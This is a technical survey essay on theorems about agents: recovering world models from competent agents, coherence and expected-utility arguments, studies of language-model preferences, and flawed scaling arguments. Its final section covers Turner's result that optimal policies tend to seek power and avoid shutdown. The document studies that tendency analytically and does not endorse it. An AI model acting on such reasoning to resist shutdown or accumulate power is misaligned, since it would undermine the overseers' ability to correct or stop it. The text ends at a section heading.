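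### A bounded failure rate on every goal

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions change their environment. Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers them if the environment has a finite number of states and fixed dynamics, and the agent always sees the current state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as the agent's own destruction.

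A goal in this theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or at any later time. The agent may also have a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The premise is that on every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every such $P$, with an error of at most

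$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Richens and colleagues extract these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. The agent must begin with one of two marker actions, and must later take the action under study in state $s$ a fixed number of times. It succeeds if it chose the first marker and at most $k$ of these attempts lead to $s'$, or if it chose the second and more than $k$ do. The agent must choose a marker before making any attempts, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

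Suppose $P=0.7$ and the agent makes ten attempts. At $k=6$, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so an optimal agent picks the second marker. At $k=7$, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it picks the first. We can infer from this switch that the median number of successes is seven, so $P$ is about 0.7. With δ = 0.1, the agent must still switch at the same place, because the wrong choice at either threshold would succeed less than two thirds as often as the right one.

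More attempts lower the maximum error. A goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51, since each attempt takes two subgoals and the marker takes one. For $P=0.5$ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at that depth. With 250 attempts, at a depth of 501, it is at most 0.033. For a rare outcome with $P=0.01$, the limit at depth 51 is 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible.

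In these proofs, saying that an agent "contains" a world model means only that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, which is right in the sense that any training method that produces a general agent must also give it this information. This does not imply that a network with a separate, explicit model will perform better.

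Their theorem assumes a deterministic agent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that randomise, on condition that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two markers always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. For $P=0.5$ and δ = 0.1, the limits are:

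| Attempts (depth of goal) | Deterministic agent | Randomising agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (51) | 0.105 | 0.189 |
| 250 (501) | 0.033 | 0.046 |

Cifuentes also simplified the goals for deterministic agents to a choice between only two sequences. The original either-or goals combine a huge number of sequences because the successes can come in any order. In the simpler version, the agent can choose, for example, between one success and a run of failures. If $P=0.3$, a run of three failures (34%) is more likely than one success, but a run of four (24%) is less likely. An optimal agent therefore switches its choice when the run grows from three failures to four, which shows that $P$ lies between 0.28 and 0.32. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

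### Why agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the very next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal whether the probability of reaching $s'$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so the probability can't be worked out from the agent's choices. Where actions differ, the choices give a ranking of the actions but no probabilities.

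Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only when agents pursue several subgoals over several steps. That conclusion depends on which one-step tasks are allowed. Suppose the agent can bet either on reaching $s'$ at the next step or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. We can then find $P$ from the agent's one-step choices alone by varying the lottery's chance of winning. Like the lottery, the repeated attempts in the either-or goals give a scale for measuring a probability. The knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on the comparisons in its tasks, and a long horizon is only one way to introduce them.

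### Recovering a model from an imperfect agent

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents at each length. They then queried the agents with the simpler kind of goal, in which one run of successes or failures is an alternative to another.

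No agent met the theorem's premise. At every depth, each amount of training left some goals on which the agents failed completely, so δ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low for the agents with the most experience:

| Maximum depth of goals | After 500 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
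| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error, probably because the agents had so little experience. Their 10,000 steps, spread over 100 combinations of state and action, give about 100 trials of each. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the final error in the table. The method therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

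However, the experimenters had built a model into each agent. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the extraction method used only the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the method works despite some complete failures, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

### Average regret over a chosen set of bets

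A bound on every goal is a very strong premise, and the experiment suggests that a weaker one is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead bounds average regret over a chosen distribution of bets, and also allows agents to randomise.

Suppose that one side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12-m$, where $m$ is the margin. An agent that picks the worse side with probability $w$ wins with probability $\tfrac12+m-2mw$. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

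$$\delta=1-\frac{\tfrac12+m-2mw}{\tfrac12+m}=\frac{4m}{1+2m}\,w$$

The fraction on the right grows with $m$. On bets with a margin of at least γ, therefore,

$$w\le\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\,\delta$$

For γ = 0.25, meaning bets whose better side wins at least three times in four, $w$ is at most $1.5\,\delta$. If the average regret over all bets is 0.05, then wrong choices on these clear bets make up at most 7.5% of all bets. The bound allows a higher error rate among the clear bets themselves, up to 15% if they are half of all bets and 100% if they are a twentieth.

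For Richens and colleagues' either-or goals, this bounds the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the rest depends on average regret and does not shrink, because an agent with low average regret can be completely wrong about a few transitions. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, this second part is 0.075 at any depth. Under the worst-case premise, however, deep enough goals determine every transition.

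Even exact transition probabilities don't determine the answers to some causal questions. Nayebi's example compares two environments. In one, a hidden coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does, while in the other, the second action reverses the result of the toss. Both actions lead to either state half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent took the first action and got heads, the second action would have given heads in one environment and tails in the other.

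### Hidden states and memory

The transition probabilities concern states the agent can see. If it sees only part of the state, whether the theorem holds depends on how the agent's goals are defined. Cifuentes proved that the randomising version still holds if success depends on the true states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. With no time limit, an optimal agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, so its only decision that matters is which marker to choose. Choosing well requires knowing the hidden probabilities, even though the agent may never find out whether it succeeded. If success depends only on observations, an optimal agent may know nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less.

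Nayebi's bets under partial observation concern what the agent will see after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain bet is at least 75% likely to win after one of them and at most 25% likely after the other. A memory that merges the histories makes the agent choose each side equally often after both, so its two error rates add up to one. If γ is the margin and $a$ is the share of test cases in which this happens, the average regret is at least

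$$\frac{a}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.25, this is a third of $a$, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can confuse such histories in at most 15% of test cases. This turns the idea behind Wentworth's repair into a bound for agents that are only approximately optimal. The bound assumes success at bets, whereas the results on belief states in next-token predictors assume low prediction loss.

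The agent's memory may still lack the probabilities themselves. Nayebi gives a counterexample in which a hidden variable determines everything the agent will see. Suppose this variable produces an endless series of 0s with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, and otherwise an endless series of 1s. In both environments, the agent does best on any yes-or-no bet by assuming that 0s will follow. Its optimal bets are therefore the same in both, so we can't use them to tell whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

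Lotteries solve this problem too. If the agent compares each event with $K$ lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, its choices give an estimate of the event's probability with an average squared error of at most $2\delta+1/(4K^2)$, where $\delta$ is now its average regret on these comparisons. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.11. The premise has to require low regret, because at an average regret of 0.05 the bound rises to 0.32.

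*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. If a single policy is close enough to optimal on every goal in every environment, its memory on reaching that state must differ between the two. How close it has to be depends on how much value is at stake in the choice of action, how likely the agent is to reach the state, and how soon it would get there.

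They tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is told whether to reach the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half of the time. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, because its training pushed it toward opposite actions and it often hesitated at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time.

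A simple classifier then predicted from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was at chance for every agent. When the agents came back after trying one arm, its accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for those with memory but stayed at 50% for the memoryless agent. These results show that the agents with memory had stored what they learned. They do not test the theorem directly, because the theorem compares the agent with a policy suited to the actual environment from the start. Nothing in the corridor shows how the controls work, so no agent could match such a policy on its first visit.

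Yamin and colleagues also proved that if the values of a rich enough set of one-step goals can be predicted from an agent's memory, then that memory determines the local effects of each action. In ForkWorld, a decoder that read the memory of one recurrent agent mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. However, good performance doesn't guarantee that the memory contains enough information to predict these values, since an agent may choose the right actions without storing how much each one is worth.

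### Which optimum supplies the premise?

Theorems about recovering an agent's world model assume that the agent is competent at a diagnostic family of tasks, meaning tasks whose best answers depend on the facts to be recovered. The agent can fall short of the task optimum as long as its regret on this family is low. Even exact optimality on a single task is not enough.

Zero training loss does not generally imply this competence, because it fixes a network's answers only on its training examples. The exception is a training set that contains the whole family. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there would be about 50,000 questions if either-or goals with 25 attempts were written for all 2,000 possible transitions. A network that had memorised the right first action for each question would contain a world model in the theorems' sense, because someone could calculate the transition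 probabilities from its answers. But its trainers would have needed that world model to write the answers.

Low population loss comes closer to what the theorems need. Suppose a network predicts the results of Nayebi's bets and a listener acts on its forecasts. By the one-decision bound on regret, an excess loss of about 0.0003 nats on these predictions guarantees an average regret of at most 0.05. But if the bets make up only 1% of the data, the excess loss over all the data has to be below about 0.000003 nats for the same guarantee. If the bets never occur in the data, no value of the loss guarantees anything about regret on them. Real networks may have far lower regret than these bounds guarantee, but the loss alone isn't enough to establish that.

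The data must also show what happens when someone intervenes. A predictor trained on millions of records of the patients with rashes could reach zero excess loss without learning what the cream does. If doctors had chosen at random which patients got the cream, a predictor with the lowest loss on those records would have to get the cream's effect right.

None of these theorems would lead us to expect Vafa and colleagues' orbit predictor to represent the mass of a small planet either, because predicting positions hardly required knowing that mass.

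Training on reward targets the kind of optimum these theorems need if the training environments include the diagnostic tasks. But as with any reinforcement learning, the policy may stop far from that optimum. Success on other tasks can't replace success on the diagnostic ones, because an agent could excel at many tasks that never depend on a certain transition, and the theorems would imply nothing about whether it knew that transition's probability.

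### What evidence would show that a network meets the premise?

Testers can estimate average regret by sampling. If an agent fails completely on none of 300 goals drawn at random from the chosen family, they can be about 95% confident that it fails completely on fewer than 1% of the family. Sampling can't establish the worst-case premise, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth and a single complete failure would violate the bound. For trained networks, this makes Nayebi's premise much more useful than a bound on every goal.

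The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. If nearly every bet has the same right answer, an agent can achieve low regret by always giving that answer, without knowing anything else. Nayebi therefore requires each answer to be clearly right in a fair share of cases. To test memory, the cases should include pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite answers. To recover probabilities, they should include a range of thresholds or lotteries.

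Calculating regret also requires the success rate of the best possible policy. In a simulator, testers can calculate this rate from the known dynamics. Outside a simulator, they would often need the world model they hoped to recover. Scores that compare agents with human professionals do not provide this rate either.

A more direct test avoids this problem. Testers could ask the network the diagnostic questions, calculate transition probabilities from its choices, use them to predict the results of new interventions, and then carry out those interventions to check the predictions. If the predictions were accurate, the network's choices would contain that part of a world model, whether or not its regret met any theorem's premise. If they were inaccurate, the network might still know the dynamics but plan badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate such an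 agent, and that reading its internal activations might then reveal more than its choices.

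## Which optimum do coherence theorems need?

Theorems that recover a world model assume low regret on a diagnostic family of tasks. Coherence theorems instead assume that an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, or that no other policy does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Neither condition is one of the three optima. A network can meet both conditions and still perform badly, or violate them despite being perfect on its training data, its data distribution and its trained tasks.

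### From preferences to utilities

The best-known result is the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) states its four axioms, which researchers also use to test language models, as in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026):

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
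- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after the same chance of getting Z instead is added to both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ of outcomes satisfies

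$$X\succsim Y\iff \mathbb E_X[u]\ge\mathbb E_Y[u]$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The theorem does not restrict what the agent prefers. A chess program that ranks losing above winning can satisfy every axiom. Nor does the theorem give any reason to expect a trained network to satisfy them.

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that reason. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If the traveller starts in Berkeley and takes a $50 taxi to each preferred city in turn, they spend $150 to end up back in Berkeley.

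Violations of independence can cost money too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options now come after a 90% chance of getting nothing. Someone with these preferences would pay a cent to swap the 10% chance for the 9% one. Suppose the draw has two stages, and the first ends the game with nothing nine times in ten. If the game continues, they face the original choice and pay another cent to swap back to the $1 million.

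Dutch-book arguments apply the same idea to beliefs. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, losing $0.20 whatever happens. As Thornley points out, these arguments restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences.

### Must preferences be complete?

Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent their preferences.

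A gap in a person's preferences can lead to a loss. They may swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since they prefer neither, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, which leaves them a dollar poorer. But Thornley notes that their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They can refuse any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If they know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule prevents the loss and never makes them act against a preference.

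This is a strong objection to the claim that avoiding losses requires a utility function. Training that penalises only losses creates no pressure to remove a gap from an agent that follows the rule. But the rule requires memory of past choices, so a network without access to them couldn't follow it.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* says that the title is plainly wrong and that Thornley needs a more compelling argument against completeness. The dispute is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Some people use the term for any result linking the absence of some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and such results certainly exist. Thornley denies only that any theorem derives the whole of expected utility from the absence of dominated choices.

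### Undominated policies

The closest candidate is Wald's complete class theorem. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the expected loss of policy π when the world is in state $i$. One policy dominates another if its loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Suppose that the numbers of states, observations and actions are finite and that policies may randomise. Then π is undominated if and only if there are positive weights $w_i$, adding up to 1, for which

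$$\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\pi')$$

The weights act as the probabilities of the states, and a policy that minimises such a sum is called a Bayes rule. If π has the lowest weighted sum, no policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have a lower sum. To prove the converse, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the different states. Because policies can randomise, the points fill a convex shape with flat faces. An undominated policy lies on the part of the shape's surface facing lower losses, and the slope of a suitable plane touching the shape there gives the weights.

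In the hypothetical town, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.6 in any weather, while going without has a loss of 1 in rain and 0 on dry days, so neither option dominates the other. Now add a hat, with a loss of 0.9 in rain and 0.5 on dry days. Neither of the first two options dominates the hat on its own, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because the average loss is 0.8 in rain and 0.3 on dry days. The hat is therefore never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain.

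The weights need not match how often each state occurs. Someone who always carries an umbrella in a desert, where it rains on 1% of days, is undominated because they do better in the rain than someone without one. But their expected loss is 0.6 a day, when it could be 0.01. The task optimum uses the true frequencies, while the complete class theorem guarantees only that some set of weights exists.

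The theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, as Thornley observes, because it gives each policy a numerical loss in each state. It therefore can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated choices.

### A cycle that training never tests

Suppose a network chooses between pairs of three items and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Its training data contain only the first two pairs, with B and C as the right answers, and the network gives each right answer a probability of 1. Its training loss and population loss are both zero. If its trained tasks offer the same two pairs, it has no regret on those tasks either.

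A trader who can offer all three pairs can exploit this network. The network starts with A, pays a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. The trader can then repeat the cycle. No held-out test from the original distribution would have revealed the problem, because the third pair never occurs there.

Now let a share $q$ of the training examples offer A and C, with C as the right answer. If the network gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is an adjustable score used only for this pair, the pair adds the following to the expected loss and to its gradient with respect to $s$:

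$$q\ln(1+e^{s})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{q}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Both are proportional to $q$. Suppose the network starts by choosing A 99% of the time, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent on the expected loss takes about 5,600 steps to bring this down to 50% if the pair makes up 1% of the data, and about 56 million steps if it makes up one example in a million. If $q=0$, it stays at 99%.

Networks share parameters between examples, so a preference cycle can disappear even if training doesn't directly penalize it. A network that gives each item one score and picks the item with the higher score can't have a cycle. Once it learns to pick A over B and B over C, it must also pick A over C. Without this restriction on the class of functions, zero loss on the first two pairs would not guarantee the third.

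Training can even favour cyclic preferences. Suppose three annotators label the data, and their rankings from best to worst are C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and two prefer A to C. If a random annotator labels each example, the population optimum gives each majority answer a probability of two thirds. If a user always takes the likelier answer, the choices form a cycle. Making the network coherent would worsen its predictions here. With one score per item, it could do no better than even odds on every pair, which would add 0.057 nats to the average loss per choice.

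### What lowest average loss guarantees

Learning still has an exact link to the complete class theorem. If training draws problem $i$ with frequency $w_i$, the average loss is the weighted sum in the theorem, so a network that minimises it is a Bayes rule with the $w_i$ as its prior probabilities.

Suppose it rains on 90% of days in half of all towns and on 50% of days in the rest, and a network learns to forecast rain from the records of many towns. After one wet day in a new town, the chance that the town is one of the rainier ones rises from 50% to 64%, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is a 76% chance of rain the next day. A network at the population optimum gives this forecast whether or not it contains anything that resembles Bayesian calculation.

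Such a network is undominated if it has exactly the lowest average loss, every problem has positive weight, and the rival policies belong to the class that training searched. Real networks don't meet the first condition because they stop short of the minimum. A small excess in average loss can include a large excess on a rare problem, so a rival that is no worse on any problem could still be much better on that one. The second condition fails for the third pair in the cycle example when $q=0$. A rival that chose consistently there would dominate the network without having lower training or population loss.

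Even an exact Bayes rule need not have a stable goal, because the utility function in this argument is the trainers' loss with its sign reversed. Suppose a network is trained to negotiate prices for buyers in half of its examples and for sellers in the other half. At the optimum, it pushes prices down for buyers and up for sellers. We can describe both behaviours as maximising a single function of the instruction and the outcome, but the network has no preference about prices that lasts from one client to the next. A text predictor is a more extreme case, since at its optimum it continues the words of people with opposite aims. The complete class theorem does not address whether a network trained on reward comes to aim at that reward, which depends on what training puts inside the network.

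### Does optimisation make agents coherent?

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues that incoherent behaviour causes losses, and that strong, general optimisation removes losses that an easily computed alternative would avoid. We should therefore expect to be unable to predict any large, specific incoherence in a highly optimised agent. This argument doesn't depend on any one theorem. He allows that perfect coherence takes too much computation, and that harmless incoherence may survive. He also notes that an optimisation process might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent and yet overlook a particular incoherence.

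The cycle that training never tests seems to fit this loophole, but Yudkowsky adds that the agent's own optimisation would have to overlook the cycle too. A model that reasons before it trades might notice that it is about to pay for something it has just given away. This is the best reason to expect capable agents to be more coherent than their training data directly requires, although it assumes that the agent treats the payments as a loss.

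Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that even perfect coherence would tell us very little. For any policy, define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less. So a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function, and so does the traveller who circles the Bay Area by taxi. The circular trip is a loss only if we assume the traveller cares about location and money but not the rides themselves.

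The objection is correct about the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts it as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues for a tendency rather than a logical implication. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Such a tendency is plausible for an agent that already pursues outcomes and wastes resources by working against itself. It is much less plausible for a twitching robot, which loses nothing it was trying to keep. Even where the tendency exists, it doesn't determine the goal. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky points out that any consistent preference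 ordering would avoid paying to go in circles.

The argument is more informative when it specifies what agents can lose. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of Wentworth's programme, describes a typical version, which assumes that selection rewards a measurable, interchangeable resource such as money, that agents distinguish states of the world, and that actions work like bets, using resources now and returning an amount that depends on the state. Its example of visible incoherence is a cleaning robot that wants polish on the floor until the polish is there and then wants it off. Anyone who selects robots by how many rooms they clean will discard this one.

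### Several utilities at once

Even under selection for resources, the winner need not have a single utility function. Wentworth's alternative is a committee of utility functions. Suppose a committee of two accepts a swap only if neither member loses and at least one gains, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Option A is worth 3 to the first member and 1 to the second, while B is worth 1 and 3. The committee refuses to swap either option for the other, because one member would lose. If A improves so that it is worth 4 to the first member, a committee that holds B still refuses to swap.

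No single utility function over the options fits strict refusals to trade in either direction. Yet nobody can pump money out of this committee, because it never accepts a trade that leaves any member worse off. In a review posted under *Selection Theorems*, a reader gives financial markets as an example of a system that is relatively hard to exploit but poorly described by the usual theorems. The reader attributes this to the theorems' assumption that preferences are complete, never change and don't depend on the path taken.

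The mathematics is the same as in the complete class theorem, with committee members in place of states. If the committee can also choose lotteries over whole plans, each undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the weights can depend on what the committee held at the start, so selection against waste is compatible with either one fixed goal or a lasting compromise between several goals.

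### How coherent are language models?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility, with some random variation, to every outcome. This description fit more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The value these models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes than in smaller models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

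These are averages over a chosen set of questions. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so if 1% of them were cyclic, a trader could still find about 200,000 cycles.

In these experiments the models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, cycles were again rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Part of the trend arises because weaker models tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25, indistinguishable from zero, for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, but a habit of choosing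 the first option is weak evidence about a model's values.

Transitivity is also only one of the axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found almost perfect transitivity in choices between investment portfolios, with scores from 0.957 to 1.000. But the models violated another standard condition, that adding an irrelevant option should not change how the others compare.

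Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings of Mazeika's team did not replicate when a model had the option to answer that it was indifferent. We can't tell from a forced choice whether a model has a preference, is indifferent, or has one of Thornley's gaps.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test much like adding a dollar to the egg. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But against the unrelated outcomes, only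 59.5% of the seven-step series never declined. Larger models were not consistently better, whereas reasoning before answering helped at every size of GPT-5.4:

| Series that never declined | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one different answer in 20 trials can make a series fail. A rising curve fitted most series closely, so the models' choices broadly followed the improvements. The sharpest contrast was within GLM-4.5, where the base model passed on 10.1% of series and the finished model without reasoning passed on 79.5%. This suggests that post-training adds much of the coherence. However, Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure, so the true gap may be smaller.

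Some of the inconsistency is structured. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain such patterns, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The example of the three annotators shows how such a mixture can arise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that a single ranking fit 36 of 60 sets of moral choices, but did not fit all 12 sets for any model.

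We should be careful about calling these rankings value systems. Chawla and colleagues also asked OLMo 3 7B which of two American cities has more people, and the mixture fitted to its answers spread its weight over the equivalent of almost five rankings. City populations have only one correct order, so at least some of the rankings must reflect errors or habits of answering.

A consistent ranking also doesn't have to motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time, which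 is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a plain appeal for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better.

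## Where do arguments about scaling replace one optimum with another?

A common argument about large AI models is plausible at each step but changes the meaning of "optimal" partway through. The premises are that larger models have lower loss, that the loss approaches its floor, that a predictor at the floor is optimal, and that optimal agents provably have some property X, such as a tendency to seek power. The conclusion is that large enough models will have X.

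| Step | Objective | Distribution | Functions allowed | Kind of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models have lower loss | Log loss | Fresh text like the training text | Networks that one recipe can train | Approximate, on average |
| Loss approaches its floor | Log loss | The same | All predictors, if the floor is the irreducible loss | Approximate, on average |
| A predictor at the floor is optimal | Log loss | The same | All predictors | Exact, on every input that occurs |
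| Optimal agents have X | Reward | The theorem's environment | All policies | Usually exact, from every state |
| Large models will have X | Often unstated | Deployment | One trained network | Approximate, and usually unmeasured |

The first step describes a real trend, but it has some exceptions. For example, when Kim and colleagues repeated a small amount of text many times, the larger network predicted worse.

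The second step leaves out how slowly the loss may approach the irreducible loss. Suppose that the excess loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size. Cutting it from 0.1 nats to 0.001 then requires a model about 4.4 million times as large. A loss curve can also level off above the irreducible loss, as it would for the weather forecaster who had to announce the same probability every day.

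The third step is true by definition, but only for prediction. If assistants in the source's texts accept shutdown 80% of the time, then assistants in texts generated by a predictor with the lowest possible expected loss also accept it 80% of the time. Whether this optimum has property X depends on the data, so we can't determine it from a theorem about reward.

The argument fails at the fourth step because the first three steps don't concern reward. Power-seeking is a good case to examine in detail because researchers have twice reworked the original theorem using different premises.

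### Why optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. Imagine a robot with these options:

$$\text{off}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{start}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{corridor}\;\longrightarrow\;\{\text{room A},\ \text{room B}\}$$

Once the robot is off or in a room, it stays there. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the reward of its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three final states. The off state gets the 10 in two of them, and entering the corridor is optimal in the other four.

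In the general proof, whenever an assignment of rewards makes the off state best, swapping the off state's reward with room A's makes room A best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour a room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many functions favour that action as favour the alternative.

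They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest expected discounted reward available from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the expectation is over reward functions. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one such number, and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two.

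The action that leads to more power does not always tend to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a place with access to three final states (a power of 3/4), and another leads to a place with access to two of them (a power of 2/3). The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the third final state is best.

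The theorems require exactly optimal policies in a finite environment whose state the agent can always see. The count also depends on how the environment divides up outcomes. If the robot could shut down in any of three docks, each modeled as a separate state, shutdown would be optimal for three fifths of the assignments.

Counting every rearrangement equally is another limitation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power away from others.

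### Replacing optimality with retargetability

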